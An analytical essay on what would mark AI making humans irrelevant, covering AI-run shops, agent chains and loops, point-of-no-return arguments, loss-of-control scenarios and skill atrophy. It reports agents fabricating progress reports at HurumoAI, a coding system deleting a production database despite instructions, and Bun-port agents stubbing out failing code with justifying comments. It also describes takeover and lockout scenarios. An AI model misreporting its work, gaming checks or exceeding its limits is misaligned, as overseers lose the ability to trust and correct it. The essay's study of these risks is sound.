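# What would mark the point at which AI makes humans irrelevant?

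## What does it mean for people to lose relevance to AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, answer customers and, in a few experiments, manage shops. As they take on more of this work, the people who used to do it may matter less to how things turn out. Human relevance is the degree to which outcomes still depend on people as workers, as decision-makers and as a check on the system. It also includes people's own sense of purpose. People have worried that machines would make them irrelevant since the age of steam. The newer debate is about whether a particular development would mark that loss, and if so, which one.

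In July 2026, Skyfall AI, a Silicon Valley start-up, offered a million dollars for a small business that it could hand over to AI. Jucan (2026) reports in *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere* that the software would run pricing, marketing, customer support and finance, while Skyfall remained the owner. Suppose the plan works and, for simplicity, that the owner is one person. AI systems plan the week, do the work and check the results. If the profits still go into the owner's account every month, what has the owner lost?

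The owner of a business run by AI software keeps the money and the title, but the business no longer needs the owner for its daily work. Whether the owner has lost anything else can't be judged from the bank balance. It depends on whether the owner still chooses what the firm sells, would notice the software ruining the firm before the cash ran out, and could run the firm without the software after five years, when the old staff have left and every supplier is used to dealing with the software. An owner who meets all three conditions has given up only some chores, while one who doesn't still has an income but may have little influence over the firm.

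The owner is still better off than the people who used to set the prices and answer the customers, who have lost the same work but receive none of the profits.

### Four things that can go separately

Relevance covers four things. People are needed for the work if the output suffers when they stop. They have authority if their choice settles what happens. To be able to correct or stop a system, they need a way to switch it off, but they also have to know early enough that something is wrong and be able to live without the system. Finally, they have purpose if what they do seems worth doing to them, which is a fact about the person rather than the output.

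People can lose any one of these and keep the others. A pensioner is no longer needed for her work, but she still decides how to use her savings, can help vote out a government, and may be having the best decade of her life. A constitutional monarch has a full diary and a sense of duty, and the state requires the monarch's signature on bills, but the monarch doesn't decide which bills become law and would sign even one they disliked. An airline passenger chose her destination, and the flight exists to take people there, but once it is in the air she can neither steer nor get off. People can also lose their sense of purpose first, as many do in jobs that give them real discretion and that their employer badly needs done.

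A rough test of whether a person is deciding something is whether the outcome would have been different if they had wanted something else. The monarch fails this test, but the owner of the AI-run firm passes it as long as a new instruction to the software would change what the firm does.

The comparisons with a pensioner, a monarch and a passenger are too comforting, because in each case other people have what one person lacks. Younger workers took over the pensioner's work, a parliament took over the monarch's powers, and two pilots control the passenger's plane. People as a whole still matter about as much as before. When an AI system takes over, no other person may gain anything, except perhaps its owner, who might not be able to keep control of it.

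People could lose control over decisions while they still have jobs. This has happened on a small scale at Andon Market, a shop that opened in San Francisco in spring 2026. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Luna, an AI system that handles hiring, stock, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Luna hired two full-time workers, but Andon Labs, the company behind the shop, is the attendants' formal employer and guarantees their pay. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that its businesses have zero human "decision-makers". They still need people for physical work that the software cannot do, but the attendants have little say over that work. A whole economy could look like this, with nearly everyone employed and hardly anyone making decisions, and employment figures would not show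 the loss of control.

### Agents, prompts, chains and loops

Luna is an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal using tools such as a browser or a code editor. While a plain chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent can look up a supplier, place an order, read the reply and order again.

A prompt, the instruction that sets an AI system to work, can be very short compared with the work that follows. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs once connected a Claude model to a small vending machine in Anthropic's office and called the shopkeeper Claudius. *Project Vend*, by the software developer Simon Willison, reproduces part of the prompt. In it, people told the model that it owned the machine, that its task was to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below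 zero. They also gave it the size of the slots and warned it against ordering far more than would fit. They left Claudius to decide which products to buy, what to charge and how to answer customers.

Claudius did badly financially, so Anthropic gave it a manager, a second agent named Seymour Cash, with the title of CEO. Cash had a tool for setting objectives that Claudius had to meet. This is a small AI-to-AI chain, a sequence of tasks in which an AI system writes each instruction after the first for another AI system to carry out. In this case, a person gave Cash its purpose, and Cash then told Claudius what to do. Direct discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways halved, though The Decoder judged the results mixed. Andon Labs has since built broader versions, in which a lead agent directs sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics.

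People's role in an AI's decisions is usually described in terms of a loop. When Claudius orders stock, for example, a person who must approve the order before it goes out is in the loop. A person who watches the orders go by and can cancel one is on the loop. A person who does neither is out of the loop, and learns about the order when the boxes arrive, if at all.

The journalist Evan Ratliff experienced being on the loop when he set up HurumoAI, a start-up with AI agents in nearly every post, including a co-CEO called Kyle who served alongside him. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents*, recounts that after he joked about a company offsite, the agents sent one another more than 150 messages in two hours about venues and dates, and used up $30 of computing credit before he shut them down. Ratliff was able to stop the agents, but knowing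 when to do so was harder. One agent gave a detailed report of a 40 percent gain in mobile performance when no development work had taken place, and Ratliff estimates that a tenth of what the agents tell him is made up. An owner who learns about the firm only from the agents that run it can hold every formal power over them and still be unable to use that power well.

On this evidence, a firm that leaves its owner nothing to do is still mostly a thought experiment. HurumoAI had made no money by May 2026. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Andon Market's owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, and Luna soon mixed up the staff schedules and placed large orders that the shop did not need. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. But these are early attempts and the models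 keep getting better, so the results should not reassure anyone for long. The first Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

So far, the money is in firms run by one person with many AI agents and no staff. Ben Broca runs one such firm, Polsia, from his living room, selling tools that automate the operations of small businesses. CzechCrunch's *Nová éra podnikání*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Polsia has ten thousand paying customers and is heading for about $10 million in revenue for the year. It also cites an analysis by the payments company Stripe, which found that over two years the number of one-person firms with annual turnover above $1 million doubled, and the number above $10 million nearly tripled. Broca has lost very little relevance, because he still makes decisions and corrects problems. When he saw that many of his customer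 accounts were running at a loss, for example, he moved to free open-source models from China. The people who have lost relevance are the copywriters, programmers and support staff whom a founder in his position would once have had to hire.

### Where the worry comes from

In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863, Samuel Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and kindly treated but no longer in charge. He thought this would happen without an uprising, because people would keep improving machines in their own interest and more of them every day would spend their lives tending engines. Machines still depended on people "for even the continuance of their species", since they could not reproduce. Butler proposed destroying every machine immediately, and added that if anyone thought this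 impossible, the servitude had already begun. This is an early version of what later writers call a point of no return. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), cites Butler and argues that machines can escape human control without being cleverer than people. If a machine acts faster than people can understand it, their criticism comes too late to help. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum productivity. The owner has the power to stop production, but he goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsold bottles before learning that he should have done so six months earlier.

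In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, according to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, by the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962), pictured a hierarchy of machines communicating so closely that they might count as one, with human scientists taking a back seat. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was "docile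 enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes that condition, which History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* omits. Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early. A bleaker account reached a wide audience through *Why the future doesn't need us*, in which Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called the crimes murderous but saw some merit in the reasoning. In the passage, people let machines make more of the decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for any human and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Nobody hands over power, and no machine seizes it. If people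 do keep control, Kaczynski wrote, a tiny elite will hold it and have no use for everyone else's work. Even if that elite is kind, life for the rest will be so purposeless that they will have to be engineered to put up with it.

### The candidates

A triggering event, or turning point, is a development after which human relevance falls and is hard to restore. The proposals are these:

1. AI systems start to prompt one another, in chains where no person writes or reads anything after the first instruction.
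2. People go on approving what AI systems do, but the approval becomes a formality.
3. AI systems cooperate on goals that run far beyond any single task.
4. AI systems build their own successors, and each generation speeds up the making of the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement.
5. AI systems and their machinery reach the point where they could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.
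6. The economy comes to run without human work.
7. People lose the sense that what they do has a purpose, whatever powers they still hold.
8. No single event does it, and people lose their influence through many separate decisions to replace them with AI, which goes by the name of gradual disempowerment.

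## How can a turning point be told from one more step?

Any of the eight candidates could happen and still turn out to be one more step in a long change that people could stop or reverse. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that anyone who hopes to prevent a takeover needs to know when they will lose the ability to prevent it, which he called the point of no return. This could come years before AI systems are plainly in charge, giving people orders and backing them with force. He argued that this later date comes too late to be useful.

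He cared about this because people who wanted to reduce the risks of AI kept asking him about careers, and a plan that takes fifteen years to work is of little use if the chance to act is gone in ten.

### Too late before anything happens

In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has built an AI system that is better than people at nearly everything and can act on its own, but keeps it locked up. Nobody knows how to align it, which means making it pursue the goals its makers intend. Other developers are about to build their own versions, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. One of them will release such a system, and only another system that nobody can trust will be strong enough to oppose it. The AI's conquest might take years, but it is already too late to prevent it.

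In the second example, many weak, narrow AI systems are at work throughout the economy, and they improve faster than the techniques for keeping them safe. They are so profitable that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at very little except persuasion. Powerful factions own the best persuasion tools, and public argument has become so tribal that nobody can get a government to take the risks seriously. Alternatively, the people who used to warn about them have quarrelled or become worse at working out what is true.

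In the last two examples, someone could still switch off every machine, but people have lost either political support or the ability to agree. No newspaper would report either case as a takeover, and anyone looking for the turning point only in what the machines can do would miss both.

Economic statistics might miss them too. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, points out that more capable AI causes both faster growth and lost influence, but that there is no reason for the two to happen at the same time. An AI system that costs a million dollars a day to run is far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might well pay for it as an adviser. Rival superpowers might keep their best systems to themselves, so hardly any of the benefit reaches the market. An untrustworthy system may not need to conquer anyone. If its developers'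 safety method has failed, the system only has to help persuade the authorities that the method worked, which many respected people will already be telling them.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, while world output was still growing at roughly its ancient pace. Growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. He warns against relying on such analogies, and accepts that with AI the loss of influence could also come years after growth speeds up. The phrase "no return" also needs care, because most of those colonies eventually became independent, though generations too late for the people who had been conquered.

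### No return for whom, and by what means?

One reader objected that a point of no return depends on what is available to stop the process, so it isn't a fact about the world in the way that an eclipse is. Suppose someone drops a ball from a great height. A net that can hold a ball falling at up to 20 metres per second will work for about the first two seconds. A net that can take twice the speed will work for about four, so the point of no return comes later even though the ball falls in the same way.

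This seems right, and Kokotajlo's wording partly allows for it, since he dates the point to the day that "we AI risk reducers" lose most of their influence. A few researchers who influence others through a blog may reach that point long before a government with an army does. So a claim that a point of no return has passed, or is near, can be checked only if it specifies the people and the means they have.

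The reader's other, more basic objection is that real influence is so complicated that there may be no single date when it is lost, even for one group with one set of means. On this view, some of it was lost when OpenAI was founded, and some when Norbert Wiener published his warning in 1960 and then didn't drop everything to work on the problem. Kokotajlo does mention at the end, as a possibility to keep in mind, that influence might drain away over several years and may already have begun to. The reader thinks this gradual loss is what really happens, and that a date is at best a rough summary of it. Which of them is closer to right depends on how quickly influence is lost. A date describes the loss well if most of a group's influence goes within a few months, but is close to meaningless if it goes at a steady 3 percent a year.

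People also use "point of no return" to mean very different outcomes. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander defines it as the point when people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. That includes the case where AI controls so much of government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course. In estimates he admits are hand-waving, he gives a 25 percent chance of reaching this point within three years of the arrival of AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, 50 percent within ten years and 75 percent within fifty.

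The "if" in that definition matters more than the numbers, because people could pass Alexander's point with a benevolent AI. Nobody would be hurt and probably nobody would notice, but people would no longer be a check on the system. Alexander also estimates a 50 percent chance of a warning shot before that point, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the attacks of September 2001 or the first weeks of Covid did.

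### Systems that can't be switched off, and systems that nobody will switch off

Gabriel Alfour, who writes on the geopolitics of AI, distinguishes two points of no return. The hard point comes when AI systems are capable enough to prevent people from turning them off. The soft point comes when people could turn them off but won't, because too much depends on them, including the economy, the armed forces, a country's standing against its rivals, and even people's love lives. He thinks the soft point will probably come first and be about as hard to reverse.

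When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers because so many users had become attached to it. This shows how attachment can make a model harder to withdraw, although only one product was involved, a replacement was available, and OpenAI kept the power to withdraw it again. A hospital or an army that relied on a model would have a much stronger reason to object to losing it.

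The usual reply is that political will can change, so today's lack of it isn't a point of no return. If AI wrecks the labour market and the state does little for the people it hurts, voters can elect a government that promises to shut AI systems down, and sitting politicians can change their minds under the same pressure. An authoritarian leader can change course even faster.

Alfour answers that he means something worse than a lack of interest. At the soft point, institutions are so captive to AI, or to the people who profit from it, that they can no longer form an independent will to govern. This definition is better but much harder to apply. An outsider can't easily distinguish a parliament that doesn't want to regulate AI this year from one that no longer could, because both vote the same way. The difference would show only when a disaster or a lost election gave people a strong reason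 to stop, and outsiders could see whether anyone did.

Even strong political will may not be enough to take work back from AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can have a working off switch and still be under heavy pressure to leave the system running, which makes handing work over reversible only in theory. They don't consider delegation a disaster as long as people keep real decision rights, a replacement for the AI, and institutions able to change the arrangement. Voters can restore the decision rights in a day, but they can't create a replacement by voting. A change of government would not have helped with the machines Kaczynski described, which people could not turn off without committing suicide, because there was nothing to replace them.

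### How much control, and for how long

People also use "loss of control" for anything from a misbehaving chatbot to human extinction. To sort this out, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works. They found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, and 12 of those were concrete enough to put a price on. They place each scenario by its severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and by its persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm once it has started. This gives three degrees:

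- Deviation does limited harm and is easy to contain. In a real case, a coding system wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing.
- Bounded loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl until people manage to take the systems offline.
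- Strict loss of control is total and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Deviation becomes bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security uses for national-level events. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict.

The scheme helps distinguish incidents like a deleted database from the end of the world, but it is less useful for judging human relevance. Stix and colleagues could not measure persistence separately, so they used the same dollar estimate for both damage and persistence. Their graph therefore treats more damaging events as harder to stop, and it has no place for a change that costs nothing, or even makes money, but that nobody can undo. They also leave human disempowerment out of the report because it is too uncertain for their method.

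Stix and colleagues write that control can be lost gradually, and that it may be hard to say when, especially in advance. They expect society to reach what they call a state of vulnerability, in which AI systems have, or could get for themselves, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be a system pursuing the wrong goals or a plain malfunction. Kokotajlo's examples describe people who have already lost their chance, but Stix and colleagues think a society could live in a state of vulnerability indefinitely if it kept testing, limiting and monitoring its systems well enough to prevent any trigger. Any institution would find this hard to keep up forever, and they themselves call such a future precarious.

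### A bank that can no longer lend by hand

A point of no return can pass quietly, as an invented example shows. A bank with 200 loan officers hands its lending decisions to an AI system. It dismisses nobody but stops hiring, and each year 15 percent of the remaining officers leave. To go back to lending by hand, the bank would need at least 100 officers, half the original number.

After *t* years, 200 × 0.85^*t* officers remain, which is 170 after one year, about 104 after four and about 89 after five. The number falls below 100 after about 4.3 years, because 0.85^4.3 is about 0.5. On that day one more officer leaves, the AI system approves loans just as it did the day before, and profits don't change. The board still has the legal right to switch the system off, but the bank could no longer do its job if it did.

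The 4.3 years depends on how many officers leave and how many the bank hires. If only 10 percent left each year, the bank would have about 6.6 years. If it hired 15 trainees a year from the start, the staff would level off just above 100 and the date would never come. It could also hire officers away from other banks, as long as those banks still had some. Training and outside hiring are two ways to stop the decline, like the nets that could catch the falling ball.

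The number of officers also overstates how much work they could do without AI, because those who stay mostly watch a screen. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who used AI help for twelve weeks. When they then worked without it, their detection rate for adenomas, which can turn into cancer, was 21 percent lower. If the bank's remaining officers also lost a fifth of their skill, the bank would need 125 of them to do the work of 100, and its date would move up from 4.3 years to about 2.9.

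Park and colleagues turned this kind of loss into a model. *H* is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of the work they hand over to AI. Skill then changes at the rate

α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

where α is the speed of learning, β the speed of forgetting, and ε, set at 0.01, a small ability to learn from nothing. People learn from the share of the work they still do, and they learn faster if they already know something. They forget in proportion to the share they have handed over. If the bank took all its work back, so that *D* was zero, staff who had kept half their skill would relearn about 25 times as fast as staff who had lost all of it. Removing the AI therefore doesn't undo the loss on any timescale that a bank could wait for.

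In the simulations, people keep most of their skill until the AI gets close to their own level, and then lose nearly all of it. They keep 59 percent of their skill when the AI is 85 percent as capable as they are, but less than 5 percent when it is 95 percent as capable. There is some reason to doubt this sudden drop, because Park and colleagues fitted the speed of forgetting to a single measurement in each of four fields, which, as they concede, leaves no data to test the model against. Their larger test compares school mathematics scores with internet use, which is very different from AI use. The drop therefore comes from the equations, and nobody has observed one. There is much stronger evidence that people get worse at work they stop doing, and that they can prevent this by continuing to do some of it. In the simulations, people who did a fifth of their tasks without AI kept nearly twice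 as much skill.

### Four tests

The bank's troubles suggest four questions to ask of any proposed turning point:

1. Can anyone observe it when it happens?
2. Does it shift power itself, or does it only accompany the shift?
3. How hard is it to undo?
4. Does it reach beyond one sector?

A candidate can fail on observation and still be the real turning point, as the bank's date does, but it can't serve as a warning. The bank could have had a warning, because it knew every month how many officers it employed and only had to work out beforehand how many it would need. Broad economic figures are a poor substitute for such a count. Kokotajlo accepts that the market value of the leading AI companies would be a better guide than world output, but we can't tell from a share price who can still refuse.

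We can test whether an event shifts power by asking what would have happened if someone had prevented it and left everything else alone. If the bank's AI system had begun to write its own reports to the board, and the board had forbidden it, the officers would still have left at the same rate, so the reports would have been only a sign of the change. But the bank would have kept its ability to lend if the board had gone on hiring. The bank lost its independence because of the hiring freeze, which everyone could see and which probably looked like a sensible saving. The freeze came more than four years before the point of no return, and for most of that time the board could have reversed it at little expense. A turning point can come years before a point of no return, and people have the best chance of changing the outcome in the time between them.

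How hard a change is to undo has to be measured in time and money, for the particular people who would have to undo it and the means they have. An off switch is little evidence that they could. After five years the bank's board has the switch, the authority and perhaps the wish to use it, but it has nobody to do the lending. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) treats the difficulty of undoing as the central question of AI safety, and proposes that no single opaque failure should be able to set off irreversible harm. That would be a sound rule for power stations, but it wouldn't have protected the bank, because nothing there failed.

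Reach matters because people who lose influence in one place can often get help from another. If one bank loses its lending expertise, it can hire loan officers from its competitors or sell its loans to them. If every bank stopped hiring loan officers in the same year, recruiting from competitors would only move the shortage from one bank to another, and a regulator would have to train a new generation with hardly anyone left to teach them. The number of jobs is a bad measure of reach, though. Loan officers are a tiny part of the workforce, but they decide which shops get loans to open and which factories get loans to expand, so whoever takes over lending gains influence in every sector that borrows.

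## Is it the moment AI systems start prompting each other?

AI systems already prompt each other, so if that is the turning point, it has passed. In Anthropic's office, one agent set objectives for another that ran a vending machine, and such chains are now common in commercial software. Nobody became irrelevant on the day they arrived, but that is only weak evidence against this candidate, because the bank's board wouldn't have noticed anything on the day of its hiring freeze either. The important questions are which decisions people give up when a chain runs and whether they can take them back.

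### How a chain runs

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the chain behind the research feature of its Claude chatbot. One of the company's test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The chain runs like this:

1. A person types the question.
2. A lead agent draws up a plan and saves it outside the conversation, because a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once.
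3. The lead agent splits the question into parts and writes a prompt for each of several subagents, usually three to five. A good prompt gives the objective, the form of the answer, the tools and sources to use, and the limits of the task.
4. The subagents search at the same time and send their findings back.
5. The lead agent decides whether the findings are enough. If they aren't, it writes new prompts and the search continues.
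6. Once the lead agent has enough, it stops. Another agent adds the citations, and the person gets a report.

The person writes the question and reads the report, and Claude writes every instruction in between.

A single agent searched slowly through the companies one by one and failed to answer the question about board members, while the team succeeded. On Anthropic's internal research tests, a team led by Claude Opus 4 did 90.2 percent better than Claude Opus 4 alone. Some of that gain probably comes from using more tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A team uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat does, and on a separate test of web browsing, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance.

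The prompts caused much of the trouble. At first the engineers let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early versions also created 50 subagents for simple questions, or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The engineers responded by writing rules for delegation into the lead agent's prompt, and so influenced thousands of prompts that they never wrote or saw. For example, the rules assign one agent and three to ten tool calls to finding a simple fact, while complex research can have more than ten agents.

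In this design, the lead agent judges work it ordered itself. Other chains add a checker, a separate agent that accepts the work or returns it with objections. They may also have a fixed stopping rule, such as a test the work must pass, so the lead agent can't simply declare the job finished.

### Loops that write the prompts

Some prominent software developers were arguing in June 2026 that people should mostly stop writing prompts. Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code: "I don't prompt Claude anymore." Cherny says his job is now to write loops, which are programs that keep prompting agents until the work is done. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent OpenClaw, advises other developers to do the same. Cherny's employer makes money from the tokens that loops consume, so he has an interest in promoting them,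 though he was describing his own work. *Bun 1.4*, a second-hand summary, also quotes Cherny as saying that in most Claude Code sessions another Claude does the prompting. If the quotation is accurate, it is already normal for AI systems to prompt each other in a major coding tool.

Osmani, a software engineer, divides a loop into five parts and a memory. A schedule starts each run without anyone asking. Each agent gets its own copy of the code, so agents can't overwrite each other's work. Written notes explain the project's conventions, and connectors let the agents use the team's other tools, such as its list of known bugs. One agent does the work and a different one checks it. The memory can be a plain text file that records what the agents have tried and what is left to do, because a model retains nothing between runs.

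Osmani's own loop starts every morning. An agent reads yesterday's failed tests, the open bug reports and the recent changes, and writes a list of findings. For each finding worth acting on, a second agent drafts a fix and a third reviews it. The loop then submits the fix, updates the bug report and leaves Osmani anything it couldn't handle. He designed the loop once and doesn't prompt the agents himself. The loop also chooses the day's tasks, which is a bigger change than automating the prompts.

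Osmani has reservations, though. A loop that runs unattended makes mistakes with nobody watching, and its report that the work is done doesn't prove that it is. The faster it produces code, the less of it the programmer understands. When the loop runs smoothly, the programmer will also be tempted to stop having an opinion and accept whatever comes out. In a later version of the essay, he adds that if he relied entirely on loops to fix his code, he would probably end up in a downward spiral.

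Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, is more worried than Osmani and more certain that loops will win. In *The Coming Loop* (2026) he accepts that they already work astonishingly well for some jobs, including security scans, performance experiments and translating code between programming languages, which he has done with one of his own projects. These jobs produce either a mechanical translation or something that people will soon throw away.

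Ronacher has had little success with code that is meant to last. When a model finds a fault, it tends to add a small defence at that spot instead of redesigning the program so that the fault can't occur. A loop repeats this, so the program becomes harder to understand while appearing sturdier. He thinks the hands-off tools of mid-2026 write worse code than he was getting the previous autumn, because an agent now works for half an hour or more without anyone steering it. He admits that this is partly a matter of taste. He also describes a loss that better code wouldn't fix. When another machine judges whether the work is finished, he is unsure of his role and feels reduced to a messenger.

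### Half a million lines in eleven days

Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool that runs JavaScript programs. He wrote it in a language called Zig, and it kept having memory errors that another language, Rust, largely prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust in eleven days in May 2026. He was the only engineer. He ran about 50 loops, with some 64 copies of Claude working at once at the peak, and the tokens would have cost an outside customer around $165,000. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the work by hand.

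Before Claude translated anything, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with it how to write each Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote up the conclusions as a guide. He then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One Claude translated a file, two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the translator's reasoning, and were prompted to assume the code was wrong.

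When Sumner ran the loop on all the files, the agents began to disrupt one another's work within about two minutes, and he had to have the instructions changed. The finished translation then produced about 16,000 errors when the computer tried to compile it, or turn it into a working program. Sumner wanted the agents to fix the errors, but some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compile but do nothing, and wrote long comments to justify these workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

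For most of the eleven days, Sumner read what the loops produced and, when something went wrong, changed the loop instead of correcting the code himself. He merged the new version only after it passed Bun's entire test suite on six platforms. The suite makes over a million checks, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped any tests. It still missed 19 known faults, which his team has since fixed.

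Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he was using a Claude model that the company had not yet released. His account therefore warrants some caution, but outsiders can check part of it. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found that it contained the version number of the new, still unreleased Bun.

Sumner hardly lost relevance, since he chose the goal and the method and decided when to merge. It's harder to judge whether the three engineers did, because he says Bun would never have spent a year on the rewrite, and the realistic alternative was to keep fixing bugs one at a time. But a company that had already budgeted for three engineers might well have cancelled the positions.

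### What gets lost between prompts

The ratio of machine-written to human-written instructions is a poor measure of power. If a person gives one goal to 20 agents and each agent writes 50 instructions, machines write 20 × 50 = 1,000 instructions for the person's one. But a general's order to retreat can also lead to thousands of further orders from junior officers, and the general is no less important for it. A high ratio becomes a problem when the later instructions no longer serve the first one.

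If each handoff from one agent to the next has a 0.99 probability of preserving the person's intent, the intent survives 100 handoffs with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. The chain will therefore usually end up doing something the person didn't ask for. A checker that catches and corrects nine in ten errors would reduce the chance of losing the intent at each handoff from 0.01 to 0.001. The probability that the intent survives all 100 handoffs would then be 0.999^100, or about 0.90.

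The 0.99 is an assumption. The calculation also assumes that every handoff is equally risky, that one error doesn't make another more likely, that a lost intent is never recovered by luck, and that the checker never spoils good work. It also puts all 100 handoffs in a single line. If the 20 agents in the first example each ran a separate line of 50 handoffs, each line would keep the intent with probability 0.99^50, or about 0.61. About 12 of the 20 lines would keep it to the end, or 19 with the checker. The person would get an incomplete result, which is bad, but better than a complete result that answers the wrong question.

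The checker may also catch fewer errors than it appears to, especially if the same model does the work and the checking, because both copies can miss the same errors. If the checker can't detect half of all errors and catches nine in ten of the others, it catches only 45 percent overall, and the chance of keeping the intent through 100 handoffs drops from 0.90 to about 0.58.

Something like this seems to have happened with Bun, where Claude also reviewed Claude. Most of the bugs that got through came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which a translator and a reviewer with the same habits would both overlook. In another case, Claude put in a temporary number with a note that a later stage would supply the real one, but none did. As a result, Bun could store only about 270,000 long file names, down from 8.4 million, and real projects exceeded the limit.

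The port stayed mostly on course because the test suite didn't depend on any model's opinion. Few other kinds of work have anything comparable. Nobody has a million automatic checks for whether a hospital rota is fair or a marketing plan is honest. A person can provide part of that protection by checking the work halfway through. If someone restores the original intent after 50 handoffs, only the last 50 can distort it, and the chance that it survives rises from 0.37 to 0.61 even without automatic checks, provided that human reviewers can keep up.

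### The crash of 6 May 2010

In financial markets, computer programs were reacting to each other long before chatbots existed. A trading program acts on prices and orders that other programs produce, and its own orders become signals for them. This went badly wrong in the United States on 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, and then recovered much of the loss. The two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash.

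The May 6 flash crash began with a person's decision. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* recounts that a trader at an investment firm wanted to hedge against a fall in share prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the S&P 500. The trader could have arranged one large sale, hired a broker or managed the selling personally, but chose a program that sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

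High-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and soon tried to sell them. According to the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), the programs then passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

This trading raised the volume, and the selling program based its sales on volume alone. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, for example, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. If other programs then traded contracts among themselves until the volume reached 100,000, it would try to sell 9,000, even though no new buyers had appeared. The program did what its owner had told it to do, but its rule didn't distinguish frantic reselling from healthy demand.

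Another program stopped the fall. In testimony to the Senate, Duffy (2010), the executive chairman of the exchange operator CME Group, described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, after which the exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. According to CME Group (2010), the pause started the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators also found that prices steadied once trading resumed. No person could have stepped in during that half-second, but people at the exchange had written the rule beforehand.

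They also dealt with the damage afterwards. Some shares had sold for a penny because automatic orders had reached "stub quotes", token offers at absurd prices that nobody expected to use. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades. In June 2010 the SEC began a trial of circuit breakers, which halted trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. A second trial, in September, set clearer rules for cancelling trades made at plainly mistaken prices. CME Group also wanted stub quotes abolished. The crash had lasted about half an hour, but finding out what had gone wrong took nearly five months. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final findings to 30 September.

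Human traders have not taken back those second-by-second decisions. But people still decided what the programs were for, cancelled trades they thought absurd and imposed new rules on the whole market. Evidently, people can remain relevant even when programs deal with one another faster than anyone can follow.

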